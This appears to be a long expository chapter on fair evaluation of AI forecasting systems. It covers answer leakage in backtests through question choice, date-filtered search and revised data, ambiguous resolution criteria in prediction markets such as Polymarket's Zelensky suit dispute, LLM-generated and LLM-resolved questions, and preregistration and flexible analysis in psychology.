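Some backtests leak answers through the choice of questions. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a developer building a backtest in 2025 might include the question, since the answer is known. If she had still been alive in 2025, nobody could have graded the question yet, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A system that knows the backtest was built in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no.

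Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can already know the answer only if it is yes.

Any question that can settle early in only one direction has this problem. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can settle as yes at any time, but as no only in 2036. If a backtest run before then includes only settled questions, every question of this kind in it will have settled as yes, and the best forecast for each will be 100 percent. The question about the queen could settle early only as no. A forecaster who judged from the evidence that she had a 40 percent chance of reaching 100 would receive a penalty of 0.16, while one who noticed that the question had settled before her hundredth birthday could answer 0 percent and receive no penalty.

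Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset had settled early in this way. In another, at least 10 percent were trivial for anyone who knew when the questions had settled. If a system scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on trivial ones, a 10 percent share of trivial questions improves its average to 0.18. Researchers are often trying to measure a difference of just 0.02.

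Writing the questions after the event creates further clues. Developers sometimes have a language model turn old news stories into questions that could have been asked beforehand. News stories mostly describe things that happened, and the questions repeat their details. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened or they were altering a real story to make the answer "no". In the dataset that included this question, weak classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

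Questions generated from the news also omit some that a forecaster could have faced. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so a program that generates questions from news articles is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could easily have faced that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. Under this rule, a tester would have to wait until April 2026 to use the question of whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to a hundred, even though she died in 2022.

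### Search results from after the forecast date

Most AI forecasters search the web, and developers commonly restrict the search in a backtest with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported the first systematic check of these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and retrieved about 100 pages for each through Google, with its date filter set to pages from before the question opened. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (directly revealed the answer).

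A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer. For the search engine DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. The model's grades matched people's grades on 76 percent of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the grades that differed were one grade apart.

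The pages revealed later events in several ways. For a question from 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile tests that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text revealed nothing later, but which appeared beside a link to a story about a launch in December 2023. A page dated 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran, running to 2025, mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether the two countries would be at war by 2024.

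To measure how leaks affect scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b 93 questions that had opened after its training data ended. Without pages, its Brier score was 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. With pages that contained no later information, it scored 0.242. With only the pages that leaked major information or the answer, it scored 0.108.

This is close to the largest effect that leakage could have. The researchers chose these 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer, and they removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside the leaky ones. If leakage had the same effect on 41 percent of a larger set of questions and none on the rest, the average score would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19. That would still be a much larger gain than most improvements to a forecasting system produce.

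A later experiment had a better comparison because its researchers saved search results before the events took place. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded results from four search services every two days for 150 prediction-market questions from September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, they reran some of the same searches for 60 of the questions, using date filters where a service offered a suitable one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results.

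| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, captured live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The live results can't have contained the outcomes, so the 10 percent roughly shows how often the grading model, which knew the outcomes, raised a false alarm. In some of these cases, the results included public facts that nearly settled the question, such as a film's review score that had already passed the threshold. The difference between Serper's filtered results and the live ones was small enough to be chance, but the other two differences were not. The market prices scored 0.176 on the 144 questions that had settled, and no model matched them using live evidence. A backtest with Exa's date filter would have suggested that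 Gemini was far better than the market.

Stricter filtering doesn't solve the problem. Only 37 percent of the pages that Tao and colleagues collected had a date, so requiring one would discard most of what a forecaster could have read at the time. Of the dated pages, 7 percent had a date later than the day they were collected. Many of these were previews of sports matches, and websites often replace a preview with the final score while keeping its address and date.

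Genuinely old pages can still leak information about later events if a current search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 outbreak. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. That high ranking can suggest that something important happened there, even if the old pages don't mention a pandemic.

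### Revised figures and Google's COVID-19 forecasts

Leakage is hardest to notice when the data have the right dates but somebody has since corrected the numbers. In 2002, after its accounting fraud had come to light, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A stock-picking system backtested on one of these databases will have warning signs that investors did not have at the time.

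The clearest recent example comes from Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes scientific software. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, ERA scores each version, and a search procedure chooses which one to develop next. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues tested ERA on problems from several fields, including forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States.

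The usual standard for such forecasts is an ensemble from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Every week, research teams submit forecasts for 52 states and territories, covering the current week and the next three, and the CDC combines them. The resulting ensemble has usually been very hard to beat. Forecasts are compared by weighted interval score, which penalizes ranges that are too wide and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower is better. For the 2024–25 season, ERA averaged 25.9, 11 percent better than the ensemble's 29.1.

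The ensemble's forecasts were made during the season, whereas Aygün and colleagues produced ERA's afterwards, with the data available on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their numbers. Suppose a state first reports 200 admissions for the week before Christmas and later raises the figure to 300. A team that sees 200 might forecast 210 for the following week, while a program given 300 might forecast 310. If the true number is 305, the team is off by 95 and the program by only 5, although both added ten to the latest figure they had.

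At least one specialist raised this possibility in the same month that the first version of the ERA paper appeared. In the blog post *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a disease forecaster at the University of Virginia called the result intriguing but warned that models which looked strong on past data had often failed in real time, partly because hospitals and states later filled in or corrected their figures. Aygün and colleagues had acknowledged in their methods that they ignored differences in the available data, but they had not measured how much this mattered.

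Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, did measure it, using forecasts that Google's researchers shared with them. They grouped 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest figure available at the time later changed. For each group, they divided ERA's average score by the ensemble's, so a ratio below 1 means ERA did better.

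| Later change in the latest figure | Share of cases | ERA's score divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the figures had barely changed, and a 31 percent advantage where they had changed most. The nine cases with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for 20 percent of ERA's total gain. ERA averaged 88 in those cases and the ensemble 189. Forecasts dated 28 December, during the holidays, when reporting is least reliable, accounted for 28 percent of the gain.

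Bracher and Funk conclude that revised data explain nearly all of the improvement. The pattern alone doesn't quite prove this. Weeks with large corrections may also be harder to forecast, which would let a better program gain a larger lead. The 8 percent gain in the 1–5 percent group also seems large for such small corrections, though the table covers only the latest figure, and earlier ones may have changed too. Rerunning ERA on the data as they stood each week would test the conclusion more directly. But if ERA had really been 11 percent better, some of its advantage should have appeared in the fifth of cases where both sides had nearly the same latest figure. Matching the CDC's ensemble would still be a considerable achievement for an automated system.

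### The live season that followed

In November 2025, Google began submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC before anyone knew the outcomes, and it later added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of programs written by Google's system matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk accept that the revised system topped the rankings for all three.

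Some of the evidence for this comes from people close to the project. In April, Google Research (2026) described its forecasts as "at or near the top" of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. For RSV, which had no public leaderboard, it relied on internal analyses. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the two leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and one of Martinson's co-authors. These ties matter less than they would in a backtest, because the teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes existed. The field was also fairly large. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists 29 groups that contributed 37 forecasts to that week's flu ensemble. The CDC published its evaluation of the flu season on 30 September. The same day, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that the CDC had found Google's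 model the best at forecasting admissions.

This doesn't contradict Bracher and Funk. They studied an earlier system that selected a single program for each period, whereas the live version combined many. They also note that the ranking of forecasting methods can change considerably from one season to the next. The scoring also differed. The public leaderboards used a logarithmic scale, which gives errors in small states more weight than the raw counts used for 2024–25 do.

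The live results are good evidence that Google's revised system can forecast these diseases. Neither those results nor the backtest shows that the earlier version would have beaten the CDC's ensemble in 2024–25. Someone who read only the *Nature* paper and concluded that Google had a leading disease forecaster would have turned out to be right, but the 11 percent gain was a poor reason to believe it.

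Live forecasting also tests the ability to cope with figures that are still wrong, which ERA's backtest left out. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a project in which every data series was subject to later revision. The teams therefore added a step called nowcasting, which estimates what the latest figures will become once all the reports are in. Even so, some models estimated too high in early January because of the Christmas break.

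### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

An answer can also be unpublished while most of its parts are public. In February 2025, Google reported that its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, had reached an unpublished conclusion about how genes move between bacteria. The system took two days to reach the conclusion, which José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out in the laboratory.

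The question was how the same small pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, get into very different species of bacteria. They spread from one bacterium to another inside a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to enter a cell, and the type of tail determines which species it can enter. The researchers had found that cf-PICIs make their own shells but take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, which allows them to reach new hosts.

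Penadés's team gave Google's system the question, about a page of background and some references. It returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the team's own. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not.

But the system had a large part of the answer. In 2023 the same team had published a paper on cf-PICIs whose title said that they steal the tails of viruses to spread, and *New Scientist* reported that the system was given this paper. The researchers then thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that their shells could also pick up tails outside the cell. The system therefore had to infer that taking different tails would let cf-PICIs enter different species, but it didn't have to come up with the idea that they take tails. Penadés told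 the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

Combining those bits was useful work, and it had taken the researchers a long time. The number of hypotheses isn't a serious objection either, because the match was the system's first choice, so it is fairer to count one attempt than five. If a match with any of the five had counted as a success, and each had a 10 percent chance of matching by luck, the chance of at least one match would have been 41 percent.

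It is harder to know how much the background page helped. Its writers knew the answer, and people who know an answer tend to find the facts that led to it more relevant, as Fischhoff's students did with the Gurkha war. The page's writers may have left out facts that would have led the system elsewhere. Someone who did not know the result could have written the page, and a few microbiologists from other laboratories could have read it and ranked their own hypotheses. If most of them had also put borrowed tails first, the match would be better evidence that the page pointed to the answer than that the system reasoned well. This was also only one discovery, and a better estimate would need unpublished results from many laboratories, chosen before anyone ran the system, with the failures reported too.

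### When a backtest is worth running

Because leakage usually raises scores, a bad result in a backtest is often more informative than a good one. A system that does poorly even though it may have seen the answers is probably not worth testing live. Developers can therefore use backtests to reject ideas without the effort of a live test.

Backtests are riskier for choosing between systems that do well. Leakage can change the ranking, because a system that searches better will also find more leaked answers. In ForecastGym, Gemini's forecasts were about equally good with live evidence from Tavily and from Exa, scoring 0.218 and 0.213 (lower is better). With results filtered afterwards, on the smaller set of 60 questions, the scores were 0.137 and 0.080. A developer who relied on the backtest would have concluded that Exa was much better, when most of its lead probably came from leaks.

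A backtest can support a stronger claim if its designers block each way the answer could reach the model. They need a model released before the events, web pages and search rankings saved at the time, data as they stood on each forecast date, and questions whose deadlines have passed whatever the answer. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the forecasting company stores between 10,000 and 20,000 web pages for each question while it is still open. This is expensive, and once newer models have learned the outcomes in training, the questions can test only older models. The company therefore considers a few months the practical limit.

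Developers who can't save the evidence can at least look for leaks and then check the result on live questions. Alur, Stadie and colleagues did both in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They estimated that 1.65 percent of its search results contained later information. At that rate, a system that read 100 independent results for each question would encounter at least one leak on 81 percent of questions. When they removed every forecast that a language model had flagged as suspicious, the Brier score hardly moved, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, the model had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in a sample of 502 search records.

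The live test is more reassuring, though small. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days of the forecasts in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. That is too few questions to show that the system was better than the market, but it should have done much worse if its skill in the backtest had come mainly from leaks.

Live testing takes too long to be practical for forecasts many years ahead. FutureSearch mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model only on text from before 2020 and ask it to predict events such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Such a model couldn't remember the outcome, but people would be asking it about a pandemic because one had occurred. A fair test would also have to include disasters that experts feared in 2019 but that never happened.

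## Resolution criteria that let the outcome settle the question

Even a test with no leaks can give undeserved credit if people wait until after the event to decide what a question meant. Resolution criteria are the written terms, sources and deadline used to settle a forecasting question. If they are written well, the judge only has to look up what happened.

### The clairvoyance test

A question passes the clairvoyance test if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which credits the test to Philip Tetlock, gives "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" as an example that has trouble passing. Governments seldom declare war now and often call the fighting something else, so a clairvoyant who knew every shot the two armies would fire next year would still need a definition of war to answer.

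Questions can fail the test even when they sound clear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, so expanding could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* starts with "Will Congress do a good job?" It first changes the question to whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40 percent on 1 December 2026, then specifies the *New York Times* tracker and which update will decide the answer. Without that detail, a clairvoyant who saw one poll at 39 percent and another at 42 would have to ask which one counted.

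### The parts of a good question

A good question specifies an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source, as well as how to treat edge cases and what happens if the source fails. Suppose that in December 2026 an AI system's report includes the forecast "expect growing turbulence in European energy markets next year". Two people each turn this sentence into a question about Europe's benchmark gas price, which is the price for delivery the following month at a Dutch trading hub called TTF. Assume gas costs about €30 per megawatt-hour at the time.

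| Part | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The price reaches a high level | The price changes sharply from one trading day to the next |
| Threshold | €60 or more on at least one trading day | 5 percent or more, up or down, on at least 40 trading days |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | Daily settlement prices from the exchange ICE Endex, as they stand on 15 January 2028 | The same |
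| Edge cases | A price that the exchange later corrects counts only in its corrected form | Both days' prices must be for the same delivery month |
| If the source fails | Use the European Energy Exchange's price for the same contract, or annul the question if there is none | The same |

If the price climbs steadily from €30 to €65 over the year, it rises by about 0.3 percent a day, so only A resolves yes. If it keeps swinging between €27 and €36, with daily moves of around 7 percent, only B does. Both questions are fair readings of "turbulence". If each has a 30 percent chance of resolving yes, and they are independent, someone who chooses between them in 2028 has a 51 percent chance of finding at least one that resolved yes. Leaving the choice open therefore makes the claim broader.

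At the end of each month, the benchmark switches to gas for a later month, whose price may differ because of the season. Few readers would notice this problem, but without the edge-case rule in B, these switches could produce several sharp "changes" a year even in a calm market.

### When the terms run out

Nobody can anticipate every edge case. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a Polymarket market on who would win the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. The market was designed to allow only one winner, but Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title.

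Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can. If nobody can establish what happened, the question resolves as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, Metaculus annuls it. Neither result counts towards anyone's score. When a source disappears, staff look for an equivalent unless the question specifies otherwise. They may also clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens, because a later change can harm people who forecast under a different reading.

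Annulment is sometimes the only fair result, but it removes a forecast from the record after the event. Metaculus warns about questions that have a clear way to resolve yes but no clear way to resolve no. Such questions reward a forecast of 100 percent, just as discarding every "no" case would. An evaluator should publish the annulled questions along with the forecasts, so others can check whether the annulments helped anyone.

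Prediction markets have to pay the winners, so they need a procedure for disputes. Under Polymarket's *Resolution*, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. After a second dispute, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. They can choose yes, no, "too early" or, in rare cases, an even split that pays 50 cents for every share. Kota (2026) reports in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that only about 1.5 percent of proposals to UMA lead to a dispute. At Kalshi, a rival market, the company's own staff check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases.

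Because of these procedures, a market often settles some time after people learn the answer. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) therefore dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule. Anyone who scores AI forecasts against market questions should use a similar date as the cutoff for forecasts, because a system that forecasts between the event and the settlement can read the answer in the news.

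### The market on Zelensky's suit

In 2025 Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes throughout the war with Russia. The rule, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, required a photograph or video of him "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. It named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source but did not define "suit".

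On 24 June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several headlines called this a suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that a community-run Polymarket account did too. Others disagreed because the outfit lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching set, according to Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* says he had worn the same outfit in Berlin in May. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had already settled an earlier version of the market by deciding that a similar outfit was not a suit.

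Traders proposed and disputed both answers. UMA token holders voted three times, and each time more than 92 percent of the voting power went against "yes". The market resolved to "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Some traders alleged that large token holders had manipulated the vote, which UMA's co-founder denied.

"No" may well have been the better reading. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* reports that earlier discussions had generally taken "suit" to mean a Western-style suit. But the rule didn't say so and Polymarket never issued a clarification, so people could learn this only from the discussions and past votes.

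This matters for anyone who uses such markets to measure foresight. Suppose that in early June two forecasters both thought there was an 80 percent chance that Zelensky would wear something newspapers would call a suit. One reported 80 percent and received a Brier penalty of 0.64. The other had studied UMA's earlier decision, reported 10 percent and received 0.01. The difference in their scores came entirely from knowledge of how UMA judges, since they agreed about what Zelensky would wear.

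The author could have required at least three of five named news agencies to call the outfit a suit in their own words, or required a lapelled jacket and trousers of the same cloth. These versions might have resolved differently, but traders would have known which question they were betting on.

Later markets had similar trouble. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement could satisfy a rule that required "permanent" peace. *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (Cross) covers a $175 million market on the company MicroStrategy's bitcoin holdings. A filing confirmed that the company had sold 32 bitcoin before the deadline, but Polymarket posted a late clarification and the market resolved against traders, one of whom said he had lost $500,000 because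 Polymarket had rewritten the terms. Even if the clarification was justified, a forecaster can't take account of terms that appear after the event.

### Who should decide, and what they should see

Judges should have no stake in the answer. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of UMA's votes, which found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one in five disputes, and that the ten largest accounts held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. One voter who regularly ruled on his own bets told the newspaper that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with nothing at stake may indeed not read the rules carefully, but an evaluator can pay judges for their time whatever they decide.

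Metaculus doesn't let authors resolve their own public questions. For especially important questions, it may name a person or group in advance to resolve them, so forecasters at least know who will judge the outcome.

Whoever judges the outcome should not see the forecast. Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* says UMA's approach included treating a market's price as a sign of how people thought it should resolve. If judges lean towards the price in doubtful cases, the forecast helps decide the ruling, and the market will look more accurate than it was. A judge who knows that a famous AI system gave an event a 90 percent chance could make the same mistake.

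An evaluator can give two judges the question, its criteria and the evidence, while hiding the probabilities and the names of the systems. Before seeing the forecasts, the judges should also decide whether to annul the question. Otherwise they may call it badly worded mainly because a system they admire got it wrong.

People with a stake can still be useful critics, since they have good reasons to look for gaps in the wording. It is best if they do this before the outcome.

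### One claim in four versions

*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes how critics of this kind repaired a claim in October 2026 on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents explore six problem areas by adding entries to a shared record. An agent had claimed that most "bridges", entries that extend an entry from another problem area, would continue to come from one particular line of entries. Five of the first nine bridges came from that line. But the agent had not defined a bridge or membership of the line, or specified which data would settle the matter.

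Other agents filed three challenges, which led to three revisions in about three days:

1. The first version could not be judged at all.
2. The second defined the line as everything descended from one named entry.
3. The third put off judgment until the record contained at least 20 bridges. If that hadn't happened by 25 November, the author would have to concede.
4. The fourth combined these terms with a 50 percent threshold and added a check on the program that would do the counting. Before judging anything new, it had to classify the nine known bridges correctly, five as belonging to the line and four as not.

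The first snapshot with enough bridges came on 25 October and contained 79. The program initially found that none of them belonged to the line, because it compared the first eight characters of an identifier with complete identifiers and could never find a match. The check exposed the bug by showing that the program also missed the five known members. After the correction, the count was 9 of 79, or 11.4 percent. The author declared the claim refuted and gave up the stake attached to it.

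The bug would not have changed this verdict, since zero is also below 50 percent, but it would have made a true claim look false. The check caught the bug because it included cases where the right answer was yes. The faulty program would have passed a check that used only four known non-members.

The author settled some definitions after seeing part of the data, and Lei and Lei acknowledge that the criterion was not preregistered in the strong sense, which would mean recording it before collecting any data. They can show only that the final version was in place 3.4 days before the judgment. The count also included the nine bridges that had inspired the claim. Excluding them would have made the test cleaner, and the claim would have failed even more clearly, at 4 of 70, or about 6 percent.

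Lei Zhenbing founded the platform and was the person behind the agent that made the claim. He lost his stake, but a story of honest self-correction also makes his platform look good. The platform had changed its rewards about two hours before the agent posted the final version, and Lei and Lei suspect that the change led to more varied bridges. They recommend that future claims state which reward rules they assume. They also found that the platform had no way to mark a claim as refuted, so the author had to list it as "not submitted". That label could make misses hard to find for anyone who later counts the platform's successes.

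### Questions written and resolved by language models

Writing and judging questions is laborious, so developers have started giving both jobs to language models. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents draft questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents searched the web to check each draft's quality, whether it was ambiguous, and whether an AI could resolve it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of these and rejected 12 (8.1 percent) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

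Several months later, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 was used to resolve any on which their answers differed. A human expert then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions.

| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulling | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1–8.4% |
| Wrong resolutions | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6–9.8% |

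The estimated rates are slightly higher than the raw counts because the researchers allowed for the small sample. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8 percent of its questions, so the AI-written ones compare well. But the AI-written questions all had deadlines within about three months, while Metaculus also hosts questions about events ten or more years away, which leave more time for something to go wrong.

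Two of the four wrong resolutions reversed yes and no. In the other two, the system gave an answer when it should have annulled the question. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They also struggled to establish that something obscure had not happened. For example, one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular orders. A lack of news about this doesn't establish that the answer is no, so an agent needs to search the list itself.

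An error rate of a few percent is acceptable for many purposes, but it may matter when systems have similar scores. Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the study, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If 2 percent of questions are resolved incorrectly, a forecaster that shares the resolver's mistakes could gain up to 0.02 on a rival that gets those questions right. To gain that much, the forecaster would have to be confident and wrong in the same direction as the resolver nearly every time, so shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole lead. Using a different company's model as the resolver would make that even less likely.

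Kota tested three other models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The best single model was wrong 17.6 percent of the time. Combining the models' separate answers, with more weight on confident ones, reduced the error rate to 16.6 percent. Having the models debate raised it to about 24 percent, because confident wrong answers led other models to abandon correct ones. These error rates are much higher than FutureSearch's, probably in part because the models worked from a fixed packet of search results and couldn't investigate further.

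The models' disagreements still helped show which answers were less reliable. All three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47 percent of questions, and they were wrong on only 2.1 percent of those. That implies an error rate of about 29 percent on the remaining questions, which Kota suggests sending to people. It would also make sense for people to check a random sample of the unanimous answers, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

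Wen and colleagues asked five models to resolve 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best model matched UMA's final decision on 89.6 percent of them. This figure measures agreement with UMA's voters, who may have been wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but some models may still have found the result online.

None of the models could reliably tell from a question's wording whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from confusing events and conflicting reports. Their result fits that explanation, but the models may also have missed gaps in the wording, as whoever wrote the suit market presumably did.

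### What exact questions leave out

Exact questions can miss what people want to know. Alexander complains that prediction sites offer few questions and that people game the criteria. Even a perfectly clear question asked in good faith may be about something minor. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care whether the eurozone is stable, but tournament questions can cover only things like Spanish bond yields, which reveal little about the eurozone on their own.

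He suggests asking several small questions that each bear on the large one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, he would ask about clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, military spending and drone sales. Metaculus likewise suggests splitting "Will the US decline as a world power?" into separate questions on national income, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and government debt.

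When Tetlock presented this idea in a class, Margaret Levi objected that such events might not add up to greater aggression, since each could have its own local cause. Tetlock agreed that they prove nothing by themselves, but argued that they can still make the large claim more or less likely. People can show how by saying in advance how likely each answer would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

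Suppose the energy report gives question A a 60 percent chance of resolving yes in a turbulent year and a 20 percent chance in a calm one. For question B, the figures are 80 and 20 percent. A yes on A then multiplies the odds of turbulence by 3, and a no on B divides them by 4. If the two questions are otherwise independent, someone who began with a 50 percent probability of turbulence should end at 43 percent. The price spike alone would have looked like a success for the report, but the two answers together count slightly against it. If both had resolved yes, the probability of turbulence would have risen to 92 percent.

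People may disagree about these numbers, and the questions may still leave out something important. Tetlock suggests having rival camps each propose the questions they expect to answer better, so that neither side picks all the questions. A camp that also answers its opponents' questions better has a strong case.

For topics that can't be handled this way, forecasters can predict what a panel of experts will later conclude. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a related measure for very long-range questions, which tests how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. These methods keep the large question intact and give it an answer that can be scored. But that answer is an opinion, and, as in the suit market, a forecaster can do well by understanding the judges better than the events.

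## Preregistration and the evidence from psychology and medicine

Good resolution criteria fix what a question means, but whoever tests an AI forecaster must still choose the model, the prompt, the questions and the rival to compare it with. If they choose after seeing some results, they can make the system look better without changing any forecasts. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means recording a study's claims, data and analysis before anyone sees its results. Medical researchers have registered trials for decades, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well it works.

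### Hypotheses that come from the results

In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the title word as shorthand for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher who does this finds a pattern in their data and then writes as though they had predicted it. Survey data in the article suggested that some forms of HARKing were common, though researchers widely thought them improper.

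Suppose a developer compares an AI system with a prediction market on ten subjects. The system has a significant lead only on elections, meaning a lead that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. The developer then reports that the study was designed to test election forecasting. These questions can't show that the system is good at forecasting elections, though it may well be, because the developer would have made the same claim about sport or trade if the lead had appeared there. If the ten subjects are independent, a system only as good as the market has about a 40 percent chance of a significant lead on at least one.

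Flexible analysis causes the same trouble even when the hypothesis stays fixed. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured this by generating 15,000 sets of random numbers with no real effect, analysing each set in several reasonable ways, and counting how often at least one analysis gave a significant result. A researcher with only one possible analysis would get a significant result 5 percent of the time.

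| What the researcher decides after seeing results | False positives |
|---|---|
| A. Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Whether to add ten more people to each group | 7.7% |
| C. Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| D. Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who has all four choices gets about as many false positives as one who runs 18 independent tests and reports the best result. Yet each choice is easy to defend, and the researcher may never feel they ran more than one study.

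Stopping a study as soon as the result looks significant can, by itself, produce many false findings. Suppose a researcher starts with ten people in each of two groups and tests for an effect after adding one person to each group, up to 50 in each. When there is no real effect, the researcher will still find one 22 percent of the time. A developer who checks an AI system's lead over the market every week, and announces it in the first week it looks significant, is doing much the same thing.

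Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. Everything in the write-up was true, but hearing a song can't change when someone was born. The researchers got the result by using the kind of freedom they were warning about.

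### Experiments on sensing the future

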